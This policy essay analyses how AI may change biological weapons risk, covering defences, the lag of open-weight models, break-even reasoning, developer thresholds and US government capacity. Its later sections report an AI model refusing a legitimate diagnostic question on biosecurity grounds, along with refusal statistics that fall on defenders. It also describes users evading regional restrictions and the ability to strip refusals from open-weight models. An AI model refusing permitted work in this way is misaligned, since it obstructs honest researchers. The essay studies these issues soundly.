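A contagious weapon may spread back to the country or group that released it. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024), a collection of essays, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that the most contagious pathogens are too hard to control to be useful to a state for attack or as a threat. Esvelt largely agrees and calls such agents "strategically useless" to states, though he notes that the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme anyway.

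He worries about people who don't want a useful weapon. By his rough estimate, fewer than 25 states have any interest in studying agents that could cause a pandemic, and their governments can be deterred. He puts the number of "zealots", who simply want mass death, at more than 1,000 and thinks nothing would deter them. Few of them have the skills for an attack.

Participants at the Livermore workshop were more optimistic about small groups. They reasoned that most terrorists want publicity for a cause, and a disease that looks natural at first brings little. Apocalyptic groups might not care about publicity, but participants thought these groups were few and small, and that AI could not replace all the skills they lack. Trials of AI uplift are meant to test that last judgement. Participants also concluded that the near-total absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation", so governments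 can't be confident that attacks will stay rare.

The risk a biological weapon poses to its user probably reduces the number of attempts, especially by states. But it doesn't make the damage from an outbreak any easier to repair, so biology can favour offence even when attacks are very rare.

Good defences might discourage states further. The Belfer Center argues that an adversary will have less reason to attack a country that can detect an outbreak early, trace its source and recover quickly. In Paxton's collection, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that relying on biological defences for deterrence could backfire, because they are generally weak and the strategy might encourage states or terrorists to seek biological weapons. She objects to advertising defences that don't yet work, so her objection would be much weaker if governments built good ones.

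### Defences that work against many pathogens

Esvelt thinks attackers need not always have the advantage. He expects defences that prevent infection to succeed where vaccines would come too late. Respirators that filter the air and lamps that kill germs work against unidentified pathogens, so governments can put them in place years in advance.

Such defences do not have to be perfect. Suppose that each infected person passes a disease to *R* others, and that clean air and masks prevent a share *b* of those infections. Each person then infects $R(1-b)$ others, and the outbreak shrinks if this is below 1, which happens when

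$$b > 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

For a disease with an *R* of 2, an outbreak shrinks if defences prevent more than half of infections. If they prevent 60%, each round of infection is 0.8 times the size of the one before, so exponential change favours the defender and new infections fall by almost 90% after ten rounds. For a disease as contagious as measles, with an *R* of about 15, the defences would have to prevent more than 93% of infections.

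Esvelt wants comfortable, reliable respirators for essential workers, who he estimates make up about 10% of the US population. For buildings, he favours a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs but does not seem to penetrate the outer layer of skin or eyes. When he wrote in 2022, researchers had not shown that the light reduces infections in real buildings. He also thought the lamps then available would probably fail to contain a new disease as contagious as measles.

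Cost was another obstacle. Esvelt put the price of the lamps at $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres. He also cites an estimate that common infections cost the US economy about $2,000 per worker each year. Infections among ten workers in that space would therefore cost about $20,000 a year. At the higher price, the lamps would pay for themselves only if they prevented every infection, and at the lower price they would have to prevent half. Cheaper lamps would be much easier to justify for preventing common infections alone.

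SecureBio's phrase "by their very nature" is therefore too strong. Attack has a clear advantage when the weapon is a contagious respiratory virus and the main defence is a vaccine that does not exist yet. Cleaner air and protective equipment could greatly reduce that advantage, though their effect on a large outbreak is still unproven.

### What AI adds to the defence

AI is improving defensive biology too. Kaelber gives the example of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common step in making medicines. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did by 2025, so small teams could make progress that was previously out of reach. He expects AI tools for biology to produce cures before they cause harm.

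Kaelber thinks the same tools already help moderately skilled people change existing viruses, and he criticises sceptical biologists such as Claus Wilke and David Bellamy for encouraging complacency. But he writes that AI cannot invent a completely new virus and that an attacker would still need supplies that are hard to do without. He concludes that governments should prepare mainly for pandemics of known viruses. If he is right, existing vaccine research would be more useful than Esvelt's argument suggests.

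The Livermore participants generally saw new technology as a net benefit for American defence against biological threats. AI can help detect an outbreak, work out who caused it and develop treatments. Buchanan and colleagues report that most of the necessary technology now exists, but nobody has combined it into a working system. An attacker can use a new tool as soon as it works, while a defender may also need funding, regulatory approval and public cooperation.

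Some writers expect attack and defence to keep pace, as they seem to have done before. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises Maxwell Tabarrok's argument that both have improved enormously over the past century, in computing and in biology, without a major shift in the balance. Part of his evidence is a graph of deaths in conflict. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. This is a fair objection, because deaths may be low when few people attack, even if defences are weak.

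If AI had cut the 65 days before the first human trial of a COVID-19 vaccine to zero, and nothing else had changed, Britain would have authorised the first vaccine on day 261 instead of day 326. An outbreak that doubles every week would double more than nine times in those 65 days. But most of the other 261 days went on trials and manufacturing, which better vaccine designs alone would not have shortened.

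## Whether to prepare before the danger is proved

Waiting for proof that AI has made biological attacks easier is safe only if a government's warning time is at least as long as its lead time. Warning time runs from the first reliable sign of a dangerous ability to its possible use for harm. Lead time is how long it takes to put a defence in place, which for a vaccine includes months of trials and manufacturing.

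Take an invented case in which a defence needs 24 months to build. Testers first see the dangerous ability in a closed model, and nine months later an open-weight model has it too. If the government starts work on the day the testers report, it will finish 15 months after anyone could download the ability:

$$\text{shortfall} = \text{lead time} - \text{warning time} = 24 - 9 = 15 \text{ months}$$

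Real officials would probably start later. If they took three months to confirm the result and three more to find the money, the shortfall would be 21 months. But someone who downloaded the model would still have practical work to do. If that took a year, an attack would be possible only in the last 9 of the 21 months.

An attack may never come. If the chance of a serious one is 2% a year, the chance of one during 15 months without the defence is about 2.5%. Whether the defence is worth paying for depends on what it costs and how much harm it would prevent.

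### How far open-weight models lag

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model to match each leading open-weight model's score on a general index. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both cover GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry tested its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

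| Ability | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General, best American open-weight model | December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| General, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General | June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | June 2026 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
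| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |

These figures may make open-weight models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because models have seen the public questions in training. CAISI found a similar pattern. GLM-5.2's developer placed its coding skill between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a test CAISI wrote itself.

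Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology alone, and UK AISI warns against applying its hacking result to other abilities. The scattered evidence suggests the biology lag is short too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 an open-weight OpenAI model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. SaferAI, a non-profit, judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

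The gap between open-weight and closed models looks a little wider in *BioStudyBench* (2026), where AI agents reanalyse data from published medical research. The best open-weight model passed 81% of the tasks, and the three best closed models passed 93% to 95%. The benchmark has only 25 tasks, so the difference is about three tasks.

Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions. Users who run such a model themselves can also remove its refusals altogether. A closed model's safeguards therefore protect the public from misuse of a given ability only until an open-weight model has it too.

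Many biological design tools are open-weight from their first public version, so there is no lag between public release and open access. Chan and colleagues report that developers released almost as many biological AI tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. A government that waits until one of these tools shows a dangerous ability may have no warning time.

Officials can gain some time by testing closed models before release. Raschka counts from the day the public could first use a closed model, but its developer may have had the same ability in private for months. A government that learned of the ability during those months could start preparing earlier.

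### Toner's adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts that AI may make catastrophic attacks easier and that some people would attempt them, but she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely.

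Toner argues that permanent control of AI would become more intrusive and less effective every year. The best model in the world costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, and an attacker needs only enough ability for the attack. She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium to make. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

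She would use the interval to build defences. Her examples for biology include DNA synthesis screening, treatments that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She says she is no expert in biosecurity and offers these examples only as a sketch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already made a similar case. It argues that controls on development and access become less practical as more developers appear, and that they block good uses along with bad ones.

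Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the interval by delaying open-weight releases, and researchers could lengthen it by getting better at predicting which abilities are coming. Prediction could help more, because in the invented case a reliable forecast 15 months before the ability first appeared would remove the shortfall, while a 15-month delay would require every capable developer in the world to cooperate.

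Forecasts can be wrong, though. Toner, apparently writing in the spring of 2025, thought the interval had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If she was right, an interval of the length in the table above has already ended. But in the Active Site trial that summer, AI did not measurably help novices complete the laboratory work, which suggests she may have been early.

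She also admits that her strategy might fail. AI could advance so quickly that several threats arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly improve models that people have already downloaded. In either case, there would be no interval to use.

### What early preparation is worth

Preparing early pays if the probability of needing the defence, $p$, times the loss it would avoid, $B$, is greater than its cost, $C$. The break-even probability is therefore

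$$p^* = \frac{C}{B}$$

A defence that costs $10 billion and would avoid a $1 trillion loss breaks even if there is a 1% chance that it will be needed during its useful life. If it lasts ten years, that is about a 0.1% chance each year.

Officials can estimate the cost from similar projects, but they have to guess the probability and the loss avoided. Forecasters in the Active Site study put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.2%. The same risk every year for a decade would come to about 2%, twice the break-even level, but this figure includes outbreaks that have nothing to do with AI. The loss avoided depends on how bad the outbreak is and how well the defence works. If the defence prevents only half as much harm as its designers hope, the break-even probability doubles to 2%.

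The formula can also justify almost any spending if the imagined loss is big enough. The same $10 billion would need only a 0.04% chance of preventing the whole loss to be worthwhile if that loss were the $28 trillion estimated for COVID-19. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.04% chance from a 0.004% chance. Many other rare disasters would pass the same test, and no government can afford to prepare fully for all of them.

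A government that doesn't act today can still act next year, when it may know more. Suppose the probability of need is 2%. Preparing now has an expected benefit of $20 billion and costs $10 billion, a net gain of $10 billion. Suppose instead that the government waits a year, learns for certain whether it will need the defence, and builds it only if so. If the defence is still ready in time, the expected net gain is 2% of $990 billion, or $19.8 billion, almost twice the gain from preparing now.

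But if the delay makes the defence late, it will prevent less harm. Let *m* be the share of the benefit that the delay destroys. Preparing now is better when

$$m > \frac{C}{B} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With the same cost and benefit, the results are:

| Probability of need | Preparing now is better if waiting would destroy more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% of the benefit |
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 19% |
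| 10% | 9% |

At a probability just above break-even, waiting is usually better unless it would make the defence nearly useless. At 10%, even a modest loss from delay justifies starting now. A defence that arrives 15 months late could easily lose half its benefit, so the delay matters even at a probability of only 2%.

The example overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that a year of research gives a conclusive answer. Even a trial as large as Active Site's would probably not have detected a doubling of novices' odds of success.

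Spending in stages has some of the advantages of both preparing early and waiting. Suppose $1 billion pays for the designs, permits and contracts and cuts the remaining lead time from 24 months to 12. With nine months of warning, the government would then be ready three months late instead of 15. If the danger never appeared, it would have lost $1 billion instead of $10 billion.

### When early action goes wrong

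The best-known false alarm in public health began at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey. Early in 1976 a new swine influenza killed one soldier there and infected perhaps 230 others. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The expected pandemic never came, and the campaign stopped in December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in total.

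Ordering the vaccine in March was easy to defend, because manufacturers needed months to make it and influenza usually returns in the autumn. But by October the virus had gone more than half a year without spreading outside the base, and the government could have kept the doses in storage. In their 1978 review for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at the start and for making no plan to reconsider. Making the vaccine would have saved time at fairly low cost, but giving it to healthy people exposed them to a risk that could not be undone.

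Britain's planners were right that a pandemic was likely but wrong about which virus would cause it. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, write that the response to COVID-19 was ineffective because the preparations did not account for how people without symptoms would spread it. Some influenza preparations, such as masks, also work against COVID-19, but a stockpile of influenza drugs does not.

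Preparing for only one scenario carries the same risk in biological AI. A government that put all its resources into stopping novices who use chatbots could miss a trained biologist who uses an open-weight design tool.

Early restrictions can also obstruct the research that defenders need. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small, informal test in which a researcher asked several models about preparing patient samples for genetic diagnosis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and an expert gave two of the open-weight models higher marks than Opus 5. In that case the safeguard inconvenienced an honest user, while the information remained available from other models.

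Such refusals may be fairly unusual. In SecureBio's BioTIER tests of 52 models, almost all the models answered nearly every harmless question, and even the strictest answered 75%. Most of the mistaken refusals were on questions close to dangerous topics. But diagnosticians and vaccine researchers often have to work close to those topics, so the refusals disproportionately affect people whose work would help in an outbreak.

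Government controls on AI could be far more burdensome than having models refuse a few requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that people may misuse AI but points out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a weapon needs enriched uranium. This is a strong objection to trying to control every copy of a model, but a much weaker one to buying protective equipment or preparing vaccine trials, which don't restrict anyone's research.

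Advocates of preparation sometimes overstate the evidence too. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US policy paper from July, cites trials in which AI helped people with modest scientific training write much stronger plans for obtaining biological weapons. It leaves out the less alarming Active Site trial. Officials who discover such an omission may trust the next warning less.

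The newest test results don't show a jump either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2, 2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change in biological capabilities".

### Planning without a forecast

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to choose preparations without first agreeing on how likely each danger is. Governments normally rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the highest-ranked ones. This works badly for new dangers. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If a defence takes 24 months to build, the government might have to start work the day a risk enters the assessment to finish in time.

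*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* starts with what a government must be able to do in many different crises:

1. Planners write a varied set of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues cover four kinds of AI crisis: biology, hacking, loss of human control over AI, and extreme concentration of power. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no questions and try to write a scenario for every combination of answers, which gives eight. The questions for biology are whether someone intends the harm, whether they have permission to use the AI system, and whether only a few people have access to it.
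2. They list government capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as shutting down an AI model that is already in use. The full list has 65.
3. For each scenario, they decide whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how much it would help and how much damage it would do, each on a three-point scale.
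4. They apply a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without causing severe harm. A stricter rule counts only those in which it could change the course of the crisis.

The choice of rule can change the ranking. Getting government institutions to work together ranked at or near the top under most rules, but it met the strict rule in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI model already in use. If a capability ranks near the top under most rules, officials can start building it before they settle their disagreements about risk.

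So far this is a demonstration of the method. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the results as tentative. Existing institutions looked better prepared for biological risks than for loss of control. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise was 38% for biology, 62% for loss of control, 36% for hacking and 57% for concentration of power.

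The biology result makes sense because governments already have health agencies, laboratories and emergency plans. But the ratings are for a generally competent government, and many health agencies struggled during COVID-19. Even a very competent government would find it hard to set up a vaccine factory without preparing in advance.

The method also can't remove judgement completely. Planners give every scenario equal weight, so a set with many terrorist attacks will favour capabilities that help against terrorism. This happened in the United States, where 12 of 15 national planning scenarios from the 2000s involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that it is better to state the choices openly. Their method identifies what a government should be able to do but doesn't set triggers for doing it.

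### Preparations that help with or without AI

Some preparations would be worthwhile even if AI never caused an outbreak. The proposals from Toner and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense fall into three groups:

| Useful in any pandemic | Useful against deliberate attacks, with or without AI | Useful only if AI raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disease monitoring | Screening of DNA orders | Tests of AI models for dangerous biological abilities |
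| Faster tests, drugs and vaccines | Forensic work to trace where a pathogen came from | Stronger safeguards on AI models |
| Stockpiles of protective equipment | | Digital marks that identify AI-generated sequences |

The groups overlap a little, since screening might also stop a careless order and forensic tools might trace a laboratory accident.

Defences in the first group pass the break-even test much more easily because they also protect against natural pandemics. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a severe natural pandemic is 2% a year, or about 18% over ten years. If a $10 billion defence would avoid $1 trillion of losses in such a pandemic, its expected benefit is about $180 billion even without counting AI-related risks, so officials who disagree completely about AI could still agree to build it.

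If a measure helps only when AI raises the risk, that extra risk alone must justify its cost. Some measures easily meet that test because they are cheap. A government could pay for 50 trials as expensive as Active Site's for less than $100 million, about 1% of the cost of the $10 billion defence. Trials don't stop outbreaks, but they can help officials decide whether to spend the $10 billion.

The Commission wants datasets, test facilities and trained experts in place before a crisis. These take a long time to prepare. Training an expert in both AI and biodefence, for example, takes years. But the Commission gives no costs, so nobody can yet apply the break-even calculation to its proposals.

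## How governments learn of a jump and who decides what follows

Preparing in stages works only if somebody notices when the next stage is due and has the authority to start it. Officials could learn of a jump in biological capability from their own testers, the developer, a company's records of misuse or the security services. In the United States and Britain, officials get much of this information only because a company chose to share it.

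### Testing by agreement

CAISI and UK AISI test unreleased models only when developers let them. CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while the White House was still drafting its order on AI testing, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. Microsoft signed with both institutes on the same day and agreed to a broader scope with UK AISI.

These agreements don't require developers that haven't signed one to show officials anything, and a developer that has signed might still use a powerful model internally for months before offering it for testing. Universities and research institutes, which make many biological design tools, are mostly outside the system. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, recommended that CAISI test the most advanced of these tools too. It also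 warned that the administration had proposed cutting the budgets of CAISI and its parent agency.

Tests can give mixed results. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), UK AISI reported in December 2025 that frontier models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. But the models struggled with the start-to-finish design of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use routinely. UK AISI also cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work.

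Developers publish more detail in their system cards, but usually on the day of release, so most health agencies get no advance notice. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. However, a sharp rise in a model's biology scores is not an incident, so the developer might not have to report it.

### What a developer can see in its own records

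A company that runs its own model can see what people try to do with it, which no benchmark can show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Two involved research on dangerous viruses, one of them bird flu. Another was a grant application to study the virus family that includes smallpox, and the other two were computer studies of venoms and toxins. All the users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, and the company banned their accounts.

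Anthropic wrote that the people involved were working scientists and that "we do not assert that they intended harm." It saw the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern were seeking out American models, not that an attack was near. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, was more alarmed. The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him calling the people in these cases "state-sponsored biological weapons developers".

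The published facts support Anthropic's wording better than Weber's. The same research could lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the report doesn't establish which the scientists wanted. But a weapons programme might look much the same from outside. Anthropic points out that the Soviet programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

Claude's help also varied. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, but only with Anthropic's weakest models, because filters blocked such work on the better ones. Anthropic judged that help mostly clerical. Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted the whole grant application in about an hour. The toxin projects went ahead largely unblocked because Anthropic had built its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.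 A government that only counted blocked requests would have missed both projects.

Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversary states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Officials who treated every such project as a threat would mostly raise false alarms, but if they waited for someone to state a hostile purpose, they would mainly catch people careless enough to reveal one.

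Bans didn't keep users out for long. One banned operator returned within days and later used another developer's model for the biology requests that Claude would refuse. Neither company could then see everything the users were doing, which is a good reason for a government to collect reports from all developers. Anthropic says it shared its findings on this case with the authorities and other affected developers in May, four months before it told the public.

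Anthropic chose which cases to publish and withheld the names of the countries and institutions. Its main recommendation, that developers offer advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, also fits a service it already sells. The argument for such programmes is still sound, because filters cannot reliably detect an expert's intent. But no developer has records of what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

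### The security services

On October 13, 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He said that what he feared had not yet happened.

In 2026, MI5 set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre that draws on UK AISI and other agencies. The centre can match what the security services know about people with what AI testers know about models. It will help less with a person who works alone, because the security services will have few messages to intercept and no associates to question.

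### What the companies' thresholds mean

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each define in advance how capable a model must be in biology before it needs stronger safeguards. The table paraphrases Anthropic's current definitions and those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | First precaution |
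|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons with catastrophic potential | Replacing the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to make a new one | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to people with basic training in making known threats | Enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people | July 2025, ChatGPT agent |
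| Google | Help to people with low or medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | None for biology | August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |

One model could cross some of these lower thresholds and not others. Google's threshold depends on an estimate of harm, so better public defences could in principle keep a model below it. Those defences would not affect whether a model crosses OpenAI's threshold, which depends on what the model adds to the tools available in 2021.

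All three companies took their first precautions without having shown that their models were dangerous. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. CSIS notes that OpenAI also called its decision precautionary. Google reported only that its model had reached an early-warning level, which it sets below the threshold.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. If its rule is to add safeguards unless it is 95% sure the model is below the threshold, it must add them. If its rule is to add safeguards only when it is 95% sure the model is above the threshold, it does nothing. The choice of rule depends on whether the developer is more worried about missing a crossed threshold or about adding safeguards unnecessarily.

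The Active Site trial, in which novices used Opus 4 and other models that summer, shows how much the two standards can differ. The trial found no measurable benefit but couldn't rule out a large one, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's precaution was a mistake. But an official who had told the public in May that Opus 4 was known to be dangerous would have had trouble explaining the result.

The standard of evidence a government should use depends on the action. Extra filters on a closed model are fairly cheap and easy to remove, so unresolved doubt may be reason enough to require them. Blocking a release or spending billions of dollars calls for stronger evidence.

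A precautionary threshold also gives only one warning. OpenAI applied the same biological level to GPT-6 Astra as it had to ChatGPT agent 14 months earlier. It would not have announced a new level until a model reached the higher threshold, however much its models had improved in between. A government that wants to notice a jump therefore needs to see the underlying results as well as the level.

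Officials also need to know how the developer interprets those results. CSIS describes an Anthropic trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, in which a score of 80% would have indicated a substantial increase in risk. One Anthropic employee scored 91% with the model's help, but the average score was below 80%. The high score might reflect that person's own skill, but one successful attacker is enough to start an outbreak. A developer should decide beforehand whether the average or the best score counts, or it will be tempted to choose the more convenient one.

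### Panjabi's triggers

In 2023, Raj Panjabi, then the top White House biosecurity official, heard that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

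In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls that he advised waiting. His team had already agreed that sustained person-to-person transmission would signal a real emergency. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found no unexpected rise. The check could have missed people infected a few days earlier who hadn't reached a hospital yet, but Panjabi promised to report back if the facts changed.

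He wants governments to prepare for AI in the same way. His article proposes three triggers. The table lists each one with the most likely ways it could go wrong.

| Trigger | Paired action | How it could give a false alarm | How officials could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert | Independent testing of models before release | The person had more training than they admitted, or was lucky | They tell nobody |
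| Somebody orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory | Digital marks and tracing for biological design tools | The customer is a vaccine researcher | The sequence carries no mark |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories | A small trial finds a large effect by chance | The trial finishes long after the model's release |

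Panjabi cares more about whether people can use AI's knowledge to do laboratory work than about whether a chatbot answers a dangerous question, so he excludes such answers, even though they get the most headlines.

But his triggers are less complete than the one he used in 2023. Most of the paired actions have to be in place before the event, so governments should prepare them now. A supplier can't recognise an AI-generated sequence by its mark unless the design tool has already added one, and officials may need independent testers to discover that AI is replacing expert judgement. The third trigger also depends on the word "substantially", which two agencies could argue about for months, and Panjabi doesn't say who would settle the argument.

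Under a hypothetical example of a complete trigger, if two laboratory trials found that AI at least doubled the share of biology graduates who finish a set of harmless tasks, CAISI would inform the White House within seven days. The health department would then sign pre-negotiated contracts for protective equipment within 30 more days. This trigger would miss any danger that the tasks don't cover, but everyone would know whether its conditions had been met and who had to act.

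Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are truly dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{all alarms}} = \frac{0.9 \times 20}{0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 980} = \frac{18}{116} \approx 16\%$$

About five alarms in six would be false. If officials then gave the 116 flagged models a second, equally accurate test whose errors were unrelated to the first's, it would flag about 26, of which 16 would be dangerous. The share of true alarms would rise to 62%, but the number of dangerous models missed would also rise, from two to about four. A government could limit the harm from both kinds of error by taking modest steps after one positive test, such as tighter access and more testing, and saving more burdensome ones for a confirmed result.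 Two benchmarks that share the same weakness would provide much less confirmation than this example suggests.

### SecureBio's proposals

SecureBio proposes three federal measures that would give officials better warning and more control over access.

**Access for independent evaluators.** Developers differ in how much access they give outside evaluators and often decide what can be tested, and no rule requires them to act on the findings. SecureBio proposes requiring an independent biological evaluation of any model the government buys or uses. It also proposes some protection from lawsuits for developers that submit models for testing and address the risks evaluators find.

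Purchasing rules are a practical place to start because the government can refuse to buy an untested model. But they don't apply to a developer that never sells to the government, such as a foreign company that gives its model weights away. If developers could earn the legal protection by passing a weak test, they would also have a reason to look for lenient evaluators. SecureBio is itself an evaluator, so it has an interest in this proposal.

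Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report growing calls for the government to review new models, possibly through CAISI, instead of relying on voluntary consultations. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that somebody is checking the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

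Standard tests would reduce false alarms, but evaluators could miss more real signals if they all relied on the same list of dangers, so some testers should be free to look for others. SecureBio offers its own refusal test, BioTIER, as an example of a standard test, but a very capable model could pass it simply by refusing the requests it should refuse.

In 2026 Virginia's legislature asked a state commission to study a voluntary version of this system, in which independent organisations would check models against safety benchmarks and award a seal to those that pass. Because participation would be voluntary, developers with serious problems to hide would be the least likely to apply.

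SecureBio wants a national standard for managed access, under which developers would keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. Companies currently set their own rules, so a scientist refused access by one developer can try another.

Anthropic's five cases show the limits of checking identity. The people involved were working scientists, and the bird flu researcher worked in a credible institution, so a check that only confirmed someone was a genuine scientist might have admitted them all. The developer would also have to ask about the purpose of the work and who pays for it. Stricter checks would probably exclude more honest researchers, especially those at small or little-known laboratories, whose work might matter in an outbreak.

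SecureBio acknowledges that its proposals don't settle who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold, or what should happen next.

### Who would decide in Washington

A few years ago, the White House biosecurity team would have been the obvious group to combine these signals. It had about 30 members by the end of the Biden administration, according to a Washington Post report that The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* summarised in August 2026. The team coordinated federal agencies and gave scientific advice to senior officials. After President Trump returned to office, the administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

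The administration also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and a health security unit on the National Security Council. It broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological threats.

Some rebuilding had begun by August. The pandemic office reopened in the spring, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In August the White House was reportedly starting a biosecurity effort involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. OpenAI had briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. Experts told the Post that this was not enough.

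A White House official replied that the administration had a "clear and ongoing" commitment and had been developing policy for more than a year. The official called the Biden-era rules limited and said the administration was strengthening them, but did not address the questions about staff. The White House released a policy on high-risk biological research in July and one on DNA screening in November. The government still needs staff to apply these policies, and a rule on laboratory research doesn't cover how to interpret a surprising test result from an AI company.

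In October 2026 Trump created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, so the decision about how to respond to a jump may fall to an official whose office lost biological specialists. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the charter gives the task force 120 days from October 15, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a risk report that will cover biosecurity.

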